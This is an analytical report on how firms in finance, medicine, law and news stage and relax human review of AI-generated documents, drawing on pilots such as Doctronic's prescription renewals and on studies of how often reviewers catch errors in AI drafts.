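The Swiss bank UBS has disclosed more than most about AI in research. *AI Powered Analyst* (2026), the consultancy Celent's write-up of an award it gave UBS, says the bank's analysts have 20 AI uses built into their work. UBS began in late 2023 with a generator for short introductory "hook" text. In 2024 it added generators for client-call scripts, video scripts and "first read" earnings text, apparently an initial reaction to a company's results. The first videos featuring AI versions of its analysts reached clients in early 2025, and UBS piloted a research chatbot at the end of that year.

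This timeline shows UBS giving AI more kinds of work. It doesn't show that UBS reduced its checks on any of them.

UBS has described its review most fully for the videos. Prakash explains in *European bank UBS is seeing strong demand for AI-generated video avatars* that AI first turns an analyst's research note into a script. The analyst reviews and signs off on the script, and software then produces a video of the analyst's avatar reading it. Each video is labeled as AI-generated. When the article appeared in 2025, more than 36 of the bank's 720 analysts had agreed to take part.

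The analyst wrote the note, so they are well placed to notice if the script changes its meaning. They mainly need to check that the shorter version keeps the right figures and any warning that the recommendation depends on. But they approve the script before the software makes the video, so they wouldn't catch a number that the avatar misreads. UBS has not said whether anyone watches the finished video before release.

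Volume could strain this process. UBS told the Financial Times that it published about 50,000 documents a year but only about 1,000 videos, because its studio could handle no more. Avatars remove the studio limit, but an analyst still has to read every script. Celent now puts the bank's output at more than 60,000 publications a year. It credits the AI tools with reducing errors, partly through more consistent disclosure tagging, but gives no error figures from before or after. UBS hasn't disclosed how many publications begin as AI drafts, how often analysts reject those drafts, or who approves the "first read" text, which is probably the most urgent of the bank's AI drafts.

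### How much other analysts use AI to draft

Deutsche Bank has a similar tool called DB Lumina. Best Practice AI's *Generate Financial Analyst Research Reports with AI*, an entry in a library of AI uses, describes it as producing drafts that analysts review and refine. Hindustan Times' *Wall Street Hiring Dilemma* reports that investment bankers at JPMorgan and Citigroup use an AI agent called Felix, whose developer says it drafted a 24-page deal presentation within 25 minutes. These presentations are not research or client portfolio reports. Goldman Sachs' partnership with Anthropic, announced in February 2026, covers agents for trading, transaction accounting and client onboarding.

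Surveys suggest many analysts were slow to adopt AI. *Artificial Intelligence in the equity research industry* (Christ, Kim and Yip, 2025) surveyed 190 analysts at 140 firms that sell or distribute research. Although 58% used AI at least "a little", average use was only 1.77 on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (a great deal). Use has probably grown since, but S&P Global's *AI Enters the Investment Workflow*, based on conversations with investment teams in 2026, found that adoption was still uneven. Some teams used AI to edit draft reports, and even regular users checked its output against established data sources.

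Firms may not know about all the AI drafting their staff do. Christ and colleagues describe a study of Italian analysts' reports in which the amount of apparently AI-generated text fell when Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023. Tools for detecting AI text are fallible, but the timing suggests that some analysts were already drafting with a public chatbot. A review programme that covers only the firm's official AI tool would miss such drafts.

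AI can also give reviewers more to check. Klement's *The upside of AI for investment analysis* discusses a study of reports that used the data provider FactSet. After FactSet added generative AI to its platform in 2023, these reports cited about 26% more sources, covered 24% more topics and contained 21% more analyses and tools. Klement, an investment analyst, sees this as an improvement but notes that the study didn't check for hallucinations. If the extra material adds factual claims, a reviewer with the same amount of time has less time to check each one.

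### Template text that nobody approves item by item

Morningstar, which rates investment funds, has been at a later stage for years, using a different technology. Its Medalist Rating, which runs from Gold to Negative, combines a score for fees with scores for a fund's managers (People), investment process (Process) and parent company (Parent). When no analyst covers People, Process or Parent, an algorithm scores that area and the report uses automated "smart text" for it, according to Morningstar's *Medalist Rating FAQ*.

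Morningstar (2025) says it rates more than 350,000 share classes (versions of a fund with different fees) worldwide. About 175,000 belong to traditional funds and exchange-traded funds, and about 150,000 of those get at least one score from an algorithm, according to Portfolio Adviser's *Morningstar adds fee and ‘fund manager success’ to updated Medalist Rating methodology*. Morningstar updates fully algorithmic ratings every month, while analysts update theirs at least every 14 months. Morningstar doesn't say outright that it publishes the text accompanying the algorithmic ratings unread, but people could hardly approve so many each month.

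The final rating is easy to verify because the formula is public. For an actively managed fund, Morningstar (2026) calculates:

0.70 × (0.45 × People + 0.45 × Process + 0.10 × Parent) + 0.30 × Price

The first three scores run from −2 to +2, and the price score runs from −2.5 for the most expensive funds to +2.5 for the cheapest. A fund that scores +1 for People, +1 for Process and 0 for Parent gets 0.63 towards its total from those three scores. If its fees are higher than those of 72% of similar funds, its price score is −1.10, which lowers the total to 0.30 and makes the fund Neutral. If its fees are higher than those of only 20%, its price score is +1.50, which raises the total to 1.08 and earns a Silver rating. Software can repeat this calculation for every fund and confirm that the text gives the right result.

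Text from a language model is harder to approve in advance than text from a template. A template produces the same sentence whenever the inputs are the same, so a person can approve its wording once and test the rules that select it. A language model's wording varies, so a reviewer who has approved 100 drafts still doesn't know what the next one will say. But a mistake in a template will appear in every report that uses the template, possibly thousands, until someone corrects it.

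Templates also produce worse prose. BlackRock tried rules, templates and logic trees for portfolio commentary before it turned to generative AI. Stratigos said in a BlackRock interview that the earlier system worked technically but had too many special cases and was "clunky, brittle, and incredibly hard to scale". The language model produces more natural text, but BlackRock can no longer approve the wording once and reuse it.

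Even templated text can be hard to check if readers can't see how the score behind it was calculated. Morningstar's earlier algorithm used machine learning to replicate its analysts' ratings, so it was difficult to tell which data had influenced a rating. In April 2026, Morningstar switched to simpler calculations with visible inputs and said the report text would explain those inputs and the result directly. It also publishes the percentage of each fund's People, Process and Parent scoring that comes from analysts, so readers can see how much comes from an algorithm.

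Morningstar returned to human analysts in Australia, and on 31 March 2026 it withdrew every rating there that relied on an algorithm for People, Process or Parent. Money Management's *Morningstar reverts to human ratings after AI backlash* (2025) attributes the change to client feedback, and Morningstar's *Medalist Ratings* says Australian clients clearly preferred analysts' ratings. The company didn't say that it had found more errors in the algorithmic ratings. Analysts were rating only about 400 funds in Australia when Morningstar announced the change, so it meant rating fewer funds, at least at first.

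The start-up AIBNKO says it creates and distributes equity research "entirely without human intervention" and can cover an unlimited number of shares, according to eFinancialCareers. No independent evidence of the research's accuracy has turned up.

### Assistants that talk to clients directly

No one can approve a live assistant's answer in the seconds before a client reads or hears it, so pre-use review doesn't work for these tools. The Straits Times' *Banks lay groundwork for mass workforce cuts as AI takes hold* reported that Citigroup was rolling out an AI avatar that gives wealth clients guidance on matters such as what to do when a savings product matures. Citigroup says the avatar will supplement its human advisers. Morgan Stanley planned a summer 2026 test of assistants that would talk to wealth clients at any hour, according to a Reuters report cited in Duane Morris' *Compliance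 Insights For Broker-Dealers In The Age Of AI* (2026).

Morgan Stanley could therefore have an adviser approve AI-drafted talking points about a client's portfolio while another AI system answers that client's questions directly. For the second system, the bank would have to rely on testing, automated limits on the answers, and review after the conversation. Neither bank appears to have disclosed what share of conversations its staff read or what results the assistant had to achieve before launch.

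| Firm and tool | Disclosed stage | No public information found on |
|---|---|---|
| BlackRock's Auto Commentary, used by Morgan Stanley | Pre-use review by the adviser | Corrections, rejections, released errors, stage gate |
| Vanguard's summaries and Expert Insights | Drafts for advisers; Expert Insights in pilot | Required approvals, errors, condition for ending the pilot |
| UBS's video scripts | Pre-use review by the analyst | Rejections, checks on finished videos, stage gate |
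| UBS's other drafting tools | In use, with no stage stated | Who approves each type of text, errors, stage gate |
| Deutsche Bank's DB Lumina | Analysts review and refine drafts | Corrections, errors, stage gate |
| Morningstar's algorithmic ratings | Automated, apparently without approval of each item | Errors in the text, share that staff check |
| Citigroup's and Morgan Stanley's client assistants | Rollout and planned test | Share of conversations reviewed, launch criteria |

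### Tests against professional analysts

Since the firms publish no error rates for these tools, the best evidence on AI-written research comes from separate tests. In one of the earlier tests, *Scaling AI-Assisted Research* (December 2023), the research provider Morningstar used more than 1,250 questions to test models on six kinds of task. The models did well at finding and summarising information but poorly at drafting narratives, and Morningstar recommended continued expert oversight. Those models, which included GPT-4, are long out of date.

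*Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) compared AI tools with professionals more directly. The team, from JPMorgan's AI research group, collected 100 reports on 25 large US companies, which two financial institutions had published before the companies' results for two quarters of 2025. Four AI research tools, from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Perplexity, then wrote reports on the same companies and quarters, following detailed instructions based on the structure of the professional reports. An LLM judge scored how comprehensive, coherent and deep each report was and how well it justified its assumptions. In a small trial, the judge agreed with human experts on 80% of comparisons.

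The results against the first institution, Firm A, were:

| Measure | Firm A's analysts | The four AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent) | 2.84 | 2.02 to 2.31 |
| Average error in financial forecasts | 17.1% | 17.5% to 27.6% |
| Error in revenue forecasts | 10.6% | 18.7% to 24.7% |
| Error in free cash flow forecasts | 51.9% | 9.5% to 18.5% |
| Correct direction of buy and sell calls after six months | 53.3% | 61.8% to 76.9% |

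Analysts wrote better reports than the AI tools and forecast revenue much more accurately, but the tools did better on free cash flow and on six-month buy and sell calls. The stock-picking result needs caution because Haque and colleagues generated the AI reports after the professional ones had come out, and sometimes after the companies had announced their results. They told the tools to use only earlier information, and almost all the citations were to earlier sources, but this doesn't fully rule out influence from later information. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may have narrowed the gap in quality.

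The more useful result for review is the share of the AI tools' claims that their cited sources supported, which ranged from 53% for xAI's Grok to 86% for OpenAI's tool. Even in OpenAI's reports, which averaged 23 claims, about 11% of the claims, or two to three per report, did not appear in the cited sources. Some of those claims may still have been true, but a reviewer would have had to find another source for each one.

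In *Can Generative AI Truly Democratize Investment Analysis?*, Pan, Cui and Yang (2026) avoided the problem of hindsight by collecting 2,845 share forecasts from Google's tool as it made them, between May and October 2025. They concluded that the quality of the investment research was limited mainly by what is publicly available on the internet, not by the model's ability. If they are right, a better model alone won't improve the research, although a bank could give its model private data.

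### Errors per claim and errors per report

In a November 2026 test reported in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues had four newer AI systems write 1,440 memos on 30 companies over 12 quarters. The systems received all the official documents they needed, such as each company's filing and earnings release, and each memo was about 1,000 words long. Software then split the memos into 77,272 claims and checked them against the same documents.

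The documents contradicted 1.2% to 1.8% of the claims, depending on the system. But 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim, because each memo made around 50 or 60 claims. If every claim has the same independent chance *p* of being wrong, the chance of at least one error among *n* claims is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For the wealth manager's commentaries, with 40 claims each and an error rate of 1.2%, that comes to 38%, or about 3,800 of the 10,000 sent each quarter. This estimate is only illustrative, because not all of these errors would be material and portfolio commentaries may be easier to write than research memos.

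Errors aren't always independent, however. OpenAI's Codex had the highest error rate per claim, and the formula would predict at least one error in about 68% of its memos. Only 37% contained errors, the lowest share of the four systems, because the errors were concentrated in fewer memos. Those memos averaged three contradicted claims each, compared with about one and a half in the other systems' faulty memos. A firm would therefore choose Codex if it compared only the share of faulty memos, but DeepSeek if it compared errors per claim.

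The test includes no memos by human analysts, so it can't show whether people would make fewer mistakes with the same documents. Human reviewers confirmed 94% of a sample of 200 contradictions, but the paper has blank placeholders where it should report how often the software wrongly accepted a claim. The true error rate could be higher than the published one as a result.

Most of the contradicted claims were wrong figures, from 61% for Codex to 88% for DeepSeek. Having software insert the figures would prevent many of these errors, but Luo and colleagues also found 132 cases in which Codex said that a company hadn't disclosed a figure when it had. One memo on Home Depot said in three sections that the company hadn't disclosed comparable sales growth, although the earnings release gave it as 0.8%. To catch that error, a reviewer has to search the source documents for a number that isn't in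 the draft.

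## Programmes that set out their stages in public

Organisations in medicine, law and news have disclosed more than financial firms about how they plan to relax review. Four programmes are useful comparisons: an AI system that renews prescriptions in Utah, the debt-recovery firm Garfield.Law, software that reports on normal chest X-rays, and the Associated Press's automated company earnings stories. All four planned to start with people checking every item. The Associated Press has the best-documented move to automatic release, but its stories were produced with templates, not a language model.

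### Prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic, a US health technology company, runs an AI system that renews prescriptions for people in Utah. State law normally reserves this decision for licensed professionals, but since 2024 Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has been able to waive some rules temporarily so that companies can test AI services. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

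A patient proves their identity and photographs the label or bottle of their current medicine. The system checks the details against Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. It then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case to a physician. It covers only about 190 drugs and can't start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

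The stages appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all parties signed despite its title:

- Phase One: physicians review every AI renewal decision for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy.
- Phase Two: physicians review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, after the fact.
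- Phase Three: physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and an annual review of the whole system.

These correspond to pre-use review, post-use review and sampling review. Automatic escalation adds a form of exception routing at every phase.

The agreement is much vaguer about what must be achieved before the pilot moves to the next phase. For Phase One it lists three measures: the share of requests that the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. Phase Two adds how often patients or pharmacists ask for a physician, and Phase Three adds patient satisfaction and speed. The agreement sets no pass mark for any of these measures. It also doesn't require the state to approve each change of phase in writing, although the state can end the pilot at any time and for any reason.

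#### 250 patients or 250 per drug class

Sources differ on how long Phase One lasts. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, which relies on Politico, describes physicians reviewing the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The signed agreement, which is the better authority, sets the limit at 250 patients in total. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of a medical journal article, gives the same limit. State officials can amend the plan in writing, but no published amendment adopting the per-class version has been found.

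The agreement's drug list has about nine classes, including cardiovascular drugs, mental health drugs and anticoagulants, so the per-class version would require more than 2,000 reviews rather than 250. With 250 patients and about 190 drugs, each drug would have little more than one patient on average. Physicians might check dozens of renewals for common blood pressure tablets and none for a rarely used anticoagulant before Phase Two began. Even 250 reviews with no errors found would be weak evidence about errors that occur once in several hundred cases.

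Sources conflict in a similar way on Phase Two. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases in the second phase. But the agreement requires review of every case for those 1,000 patients, and the state repeated in April 2026 that a clinician must review each prescription soon after the system issues it. Checking only 10% would skip full post-use review and go straight to sampling.

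#### What the first five months showed

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of its pilot. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%.

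Coverage also cites a 97% agreement rate, which comes from the same cases. When the first physician asked for more information, a second physician reviewed the case. According to Fierce Healthcare, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. The 91% figure is therefore the first reviewer's agreement rate, and it is a better estimate of how often a single reviewer would have released the renewal unchanged. The 97% figure can't be lower because a second opinion can only add approvals.

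At these rates, about 720 of every 1,000 requests would be recommended for renewal. The first physician would accept about 655 of those recommendations and question 65. After the second reading, there would still be about 22 that neither physician supported. Physicians would consider about 193 of the 280 escalations justified and 87 too cautious, based on the published split of 69% to 31%.

However, a physician and the AI can agree and both be wrong. The published account describes second readings only for cases that the first physician questioned, so that process could not catch a renewal that the first physician wrongly approved. Physicians also judged each renewal on the information that the AI had gathered. If the system failed to ask about a symptom, the reviewer might not have known that anything was missing. A reviewer who checks a portfolio commentary against the same data that the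 model received may likewise not know if something is missing.

Doctronic's own physicians carried out the reviews, and the sample was small. The state has since begun an independent review. In an earlier update, about three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Where its system and physicians disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk no higher than "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the state considered harm to typical users unlikely. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

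Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to the overcautious escalations. The state said it wasn't rushing to reduce overcaution. If the company changes the system, the agreement rates from Phase One will apply to an older version, and a careful programme would require at least some new review before the tuned version could advance to the next stage.

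#### Where the 99.2% figure comes from

Doctronic claimed in its proposal to the state that its AI's treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99.2% of cases. The figure comes from a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth consultations, and both of the company's founders were among its authors. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of the same cases.

The study didn't test prescription renewals. Urgent care clinicians deal with new complaints, while a renewal depends on whether a long-term treatment is still working and safe. The pilot's 91% agreement rate is lower than the study's 99.2% and measures something different, but it is much better evidence about renewals. Firms that buy a drafting tool face a similar choice between a supplier's high result on another task and a lower result on their own documents.

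#### The doctors' objections and the state's reply

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter recommending that the state suspend the programme immediately. They said the board had learned of the programme only after it went live. They also argued that each refill requires a clinical reassessment of matters such as doses, side effects and drug interactions, and that patients who skip it may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The company's proposal had presented the pilot as an opportunity for the board to learn.

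The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), two officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a licensed physician was still approving every renewal. They promised that Doctronic would have to demonstrate "consistent safety" before Phase Two, and invited the board to examine the pilot's data.

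Their reply is a good reason not to suspend Phase One, but it doesn't resolve the objection to the later phases, when prescriptions would go out before a physician had seen them. In a June letter to the board, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, argued that agreement rates alone don't establish that a system is safe to use independently. It urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence showed that they were safe. It wanted tests of whether the system missed clinically significant problems, as well as whether it reached the same answer as a physician.

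The state's best argument is that comparing the AI with an ideal consultation would hold it to a higher standard than existing practice. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026), officials point out that doctors often approve refill requests from a queue without much individual review. Utah pharmacists can also dispense emergency refills of some medicines without the prescriber's authorisation. But officials concede in the memorandum that missing medical records matter most in the care of long-term conditions, where Doctronic operates.

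Officials decided against recommending that the AI have access to patients' full medical records. They preferred that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or speak to a clinician, and record the reasons if patients declined. They also proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the list and adding checks for other higher-risk drugs. For example, patients on certain anticoagulants would answer questions about bleeding before each refill, and any case with a worrying answer would go to a physician.

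#### Where the pilot stands

In July, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In October, the Hungarian news report *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (Origo, 2026) still described physicians approving every recommended renewal. We found no later evidence of a move to Phase Two. The best-documented staged programme has therefore produced results only from its first stage.

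It is also unclear how long the pilot can continue under its original terms. The agreement lasts 12 months from signature and can be extended once, by up to 12 months. The signatures on the published copy are from October 2025, so the first term would end in October 2026, but the medical board dates the agreement to 6 January 2026. No announcement of an extension was found.

Utah has approved other pilots with different stage sizes. In one, Nolla Health's app can prescribe eight acne creams and gels without a doctor writing the prescription. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a physician will check prescriptions for the first 100 patients before release, those for the next 400 in weekly reviews after release, and then at least 10% each month. A physician chosen by the medical board will oversee the reviews.

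Two other companies, August AI and Expect Fitness, need written approval from regulators before they can reduce human oversight. August AI's system renews prescriptions, much as Doctronic's does, while Expect Fitness's drafts home exercise plans, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). This improves on the Doctronic agreement because someone outside the company must decide that the evidence is good enough.

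### Letters and claims at Garfield.Law

Garfield.Law's plan to move from checking every document to risk-based sampling is much less detailed than Doctronic's. The firm's AI system handles debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims process, from a polite reminder to documents for trial. Its founder, Philip Young, didn't publish a document count, error rate or date that would trigger the change.

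According to the SRA, the system takes a step only if the client approves it. Moving to sampling would therefore remove the solicitor's check from most documents but keep the client's approval.

These two checks catch different errors. A builder who is owed £4,000 knows whether the customer has paid and when the work finished, but may not notice that the letter claims interest at the wrong rate or leaves out something the court expects. The client can replace the solicitor much more easily in checking the facts than in checking the law.

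The ban on proposing case law reduces the legal risk, because an untrained client never has to recognise an invented precedent. The same approach would suit a wealth manager that doesn't trust its model to explain why a share price moved. The firm could prohibit these explanations or have the model choose from a list an analyst has approved.

Low prices put pressure on full review. Garfield advertised letters before claim at £7.50 each when it launched, which pays for very little of a solicitor's time. There appears to be no public announcement that Young has moved to sampling, and no published figures for how many documents he corrected. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the firm still reviews everything or has relaxed its checks without saying so.

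### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

Many chest X-rays show nothing wrong, but a radiologist normally has to read each one and write a report. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, uses exception routing. It writes the final report for X-rays that it classifies as normal with high confidence and leaves the rest to a radiologist.

Oxipit described three stages when it announced ChestLink's European approval in 2022. First, the software analyses a hospital's old X-rays, and the hospital compares the results with its radiologists' reports to estimate how many it could safely automate. Next, the software reports on new X-rays under a radiologist's supervision. Finally, it releases reports on normal X-rays by itself. The first stage is useful to a firm with years of archived documents, because the firm can make thousands of comparisons before the software affects anyone.

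The main safety measure is sensitivity, the share of abnormal X-rays that the software holds back for a radiologist. It is equivalent to a reviewer's detection rate. Keski-Filppula and colleagues (2022), one of whom worked for Oxipit, tested the software on 9,579 X-rays from primary care in Oulu, Finland, and found a sensitivity of 99.8%. The software cleared 1,692 normal X-rays, 17.7% of the total, and wrongly cleared nine abnormal ones. Radiologists who reviewed the nine found mostly slight abnormalities and no critical ones.

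Plesner and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested ChestLink on 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals, where far more people were ill. Sensitivity was still 99.1%, compared with 72.3% for the radiologists' original reports. The software held back 616 of the 617 cases with critical abnormalities. But it could clear only 120 normal X-rays, or 7.8% of the total, so it would have saved much less work than in Finland.

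High sensitivity doesn't guarantee a low error rate among the reports that are released. In the Finnish study, the software cleared 1,701 X-rays, including the nine errors, so about 0.5% of the released reports would have been wrong. In Denmark it cleared 130, of which ten (7.7%) were abnormal. The rates differed so much, despite similar sensitivity, because a much larger share of the Danish X-rays were abnormal. A drafting tool's error rate could rise in the same way if a firm tested it on simple portfolios and then used it for complicated ones.

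The kind of error matters as well, and a gate that only counted errors would not capture it. In a 2024 study of another AI tool, Plesner and colleagues found that it could exclude disease in roughly a quarter to a half of normal X-rays while keeping sensitivity at 98% or higher. But the AI's mistakes were, on average, more serious for patients than the radiologists'.

ChestLink's European CE mark permits it to report normal chest X-rays autonomously. It is certified as a class IIb medical device, the second-highest of the EU's four risk classes. No FDA authorisation for this use in the US was found. The published evidence on its accuracy comes mainly from retrospective studies, in which a radiologist had already reported every X-ray. A hospital that released reports without a radiologist would need a further check, such as reviewing a random sample, to find out whether its error rate was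 similar to the rate in those studies.

### Automated earnings stories at the Associated Press

The Associated Press (AP), a news agency, began automating short stories about US companies' quarterly results in July 2014. It used Wordsmith, template software from Automated Insights, with financial data from Zacks Investment Research. The software selected sentences according to rules, for example using one wording if profits beat analysts' forecasts and another if they fell short. Automation raised AP's output of these stories from about 300 a quarter to about 3,000.

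At first, AP's journalists checked every automated story. They recorded the errors and sent them to the supplier, Automated Insights, which changed the software. In October 2014, after about three months, AP began releasing stories without anyone reading them first. The Verge reported in January 2015 that, according to AP and Automated Insights, the automated stories contained fewer errors than the earlier human-written ones. The move was successful, but neither company published an error rate that the stories had to meet before AP stopped checking them.

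Repeated correction works well with templates, because fixing a faulty rule prevents the same mistake in every later story. With a language model, a firm can change the instructions or add a check, but the model may still make a similar mistake in different words.

Template errors can go unnoticed during the review period if the circumstances that trigger them don't occur in that time. *Guide to Automated Journalism* (Graefe, 2016) describes an AP story from July 2015 that said Netflix's share price had fallen 71% since the start of the year, when it had more than doubled. Netflix had recently split each share into seven, which lowered the price of each share without making investors poorer, and the software hadn't allowed for this. If a price doubles and each share then becomes seven, the new price is two-sevenths of the original, an apparent fall of about 71%.

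The inputs to that calculation were correct, so the story would have passed a check that only compared them with the source. The same problem arises in portfolio software with share splits, mergers and currency changes.

### How the programmes compare

| | Doctronic | Garfield.Law | ChestLink | AP earnings stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Output** | Prescription renewals | Debt-recovery letters and court documents | Reports on normal chest X-rays | Short news stories |
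| **Planned stages** | Review before release for 250 patients, after release for 1,000, then 5–10% monthly | Every document, then a risk-based sample | Test on old X-rays, supervised use, automatic release | Every story edited, then automatic release |
| **Condition for the next stage** | Named measures without pass marks | The founder's confidence | Hospital's test results; no common pass mark found | No published threshold |
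| **Main finding** | First physician agreed with 91% of recommended renewals | No error figures found | Sensitivity of 99.1% and 99.8% in two studies | Fewer errors than human-written stories, according to AP |
| **Latest known position** | Phase One, October 2026 | Sampling planned; no evidence found of the move | CE-marked for autonomous use; no FDA authorisation found | Automatic release from October 2014 |

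### What carries over to investment commentary

The order of Doctronic's stages would work for the wealth manager that issues 10,000 commentaries a quarter, but the stage sizes wouldn't. The firm would finish checking 250 commentaries before release and 1,000 afterwards within its first quarter. Those reviews would cover only an eighth of the quarter's output and one set of market conditions. A model that described a quarter of rising prices accurately might still make mistakes in the next one, when a fund suspended withdrawals or a benchmark changed. The firm needs a minimum period as well as a minimum number of reviews.

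It also needs separate counts for different kinds of portfolio. If 2% of clients invest with borrowed money, a random sample of 250 commentaries would include about five for those clients, far too few to justify relaxing review for them.

Some of the protections in these programmes have no equivalent in investment commentary. A pharmacist can question an AI prescription renewal before the patient receives the medicine, and Garfield's clients know the facts of their own disputes. A doctor who receives a normal X-ray report for a patient who is coughing blood has good reason to doubt it. The wealth manager can't rely on its clients to catch errors, since few are likely to check their returns.

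AP's results are relevant to figures and sentences that the firm's software inserts by rule. They are weak evidence of how often a language model will invent a cause or omit a warning, so a firm that uses both methods should measure their errors separately.

Investment firms have an advantage over the medical programmes because a client's fee or closing cash balance usually has one correct value in the firm's records. Two physicians can reasonably disagree about whether a patient needs another blood test, which makes an agreement rate hard to interpret. The wealth manager could therefore set a numerical pass mark for factual claims more easily than Utah could for renewals, and use human judgment mainly for explanations, balance and omissions.

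## How well reviewers catch errors in AI drafts

Pre-use review protects clients only if the reviewer notices the draft's errors. None of the financial firms described above appears to have published how often its reviewers catch errors. The best evidence comes from experiments, mostly in medicine, in which researchers planted errors in drafts and asked professionals to review them. In the experiment that most resembles document review, doctors caught about a third of the faulty drafts.

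### Doctors reviewing replies to patients

Many US patients send their doctors questions through an online portal, and some clinics now use AI to draft the replies. In a 2025 experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues gave 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, to 20 primary care doctors from 13 sites. Four of the drafts contained errors. The doctors could edit each draft before "sending" it.

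In a study summarized in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed 18 AI drafts, four of which contained errors. On average, each doctor missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each faulty draft, and only one doctor corrected all four. As a result, about 15% of the replies still contained an error after review.

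Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors. One draft misspelt a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth, which only five doctors caught, attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

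Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least a fifth must have edited the draft but left the error in. A firm that treats edits as proof of careful review would have counted those doctors as careful.

In a survey afterwards, 90% of the doctors agreed that the tool's drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use. A clinic that relied on its doctors' opinions to judge whether review was working would have been reassured.

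The experiment included only 20 doctors and four errors, so the one-third detection rate is a rough estimate. The doctors also were not replying to real patients.

### Reviewers who did better

Radiologists coped better with faulty drafts in a small trial. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), one radiologist and two trainees reported on 20 chest CT scans. They wrote some reports by correcting a simulated AI draft and others by filling in the usual template for a normal scan. Half the AI drafts contained one to three planted errors.

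The finished reports averaged 0.27 clinically significant errors with the AI draft and 0.38 with the template, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The median time per report fell from 573 to 435 seconds. These results are encouraging, but 59 reports are too few to rule out a modest rise in errors. Four of the seven authors also worked part-time for a radiology AI company.

People can also find many errors when that is their only task. In *RadMatch* (2026), a study of how to score AI-written radiology reports, four radiologists marked errors in reports that contained a known number of planted ones. They marked an average of 1.3 errors per reading in reports with one or two planted errors, 2.7 in those with three or four, and 4.2 in those with five to seven. These averages suggest that the radiologists found most of the planted errors, though some marks may not correspond to planted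 errors. They raised only three false alarms in 32 readings of reports with no planted errors.

*For the record*, a 2026 review of research on clinical notes, also reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a doctor who has just dictated a note already knows what it should say, which may make the errors easier to catch.

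The task itself probably explains much of the difference. A radiologist has to look at the scan to correct a draft report, so reviewing still involves most of the original work. A doctor can approve a plausible reply without first deciding what they would have written. The wealth manager's reviewer is more like the doctor, because they can read a whole commentary without opening the client's records.

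Law has no comparable numbers. In *From Process to Evidence*, an analysis of the New York court system's rules on AI, Williams (2026) writes that existing studies measure how often particular legal AI tools fail but not how likely a reviewer is to catch the failures. None of the experiments described here used investment reports, so a wealth manager can't take a detection rate from them, though it can still learn which conditions make reviewers miss errors.

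### Automation bias

The clearest measurement of automation bias comes from a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each one on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging. They saw a suggested rating next to each image and believed it came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

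| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. A firm can't solve the problem just by giving the review to senior staff.

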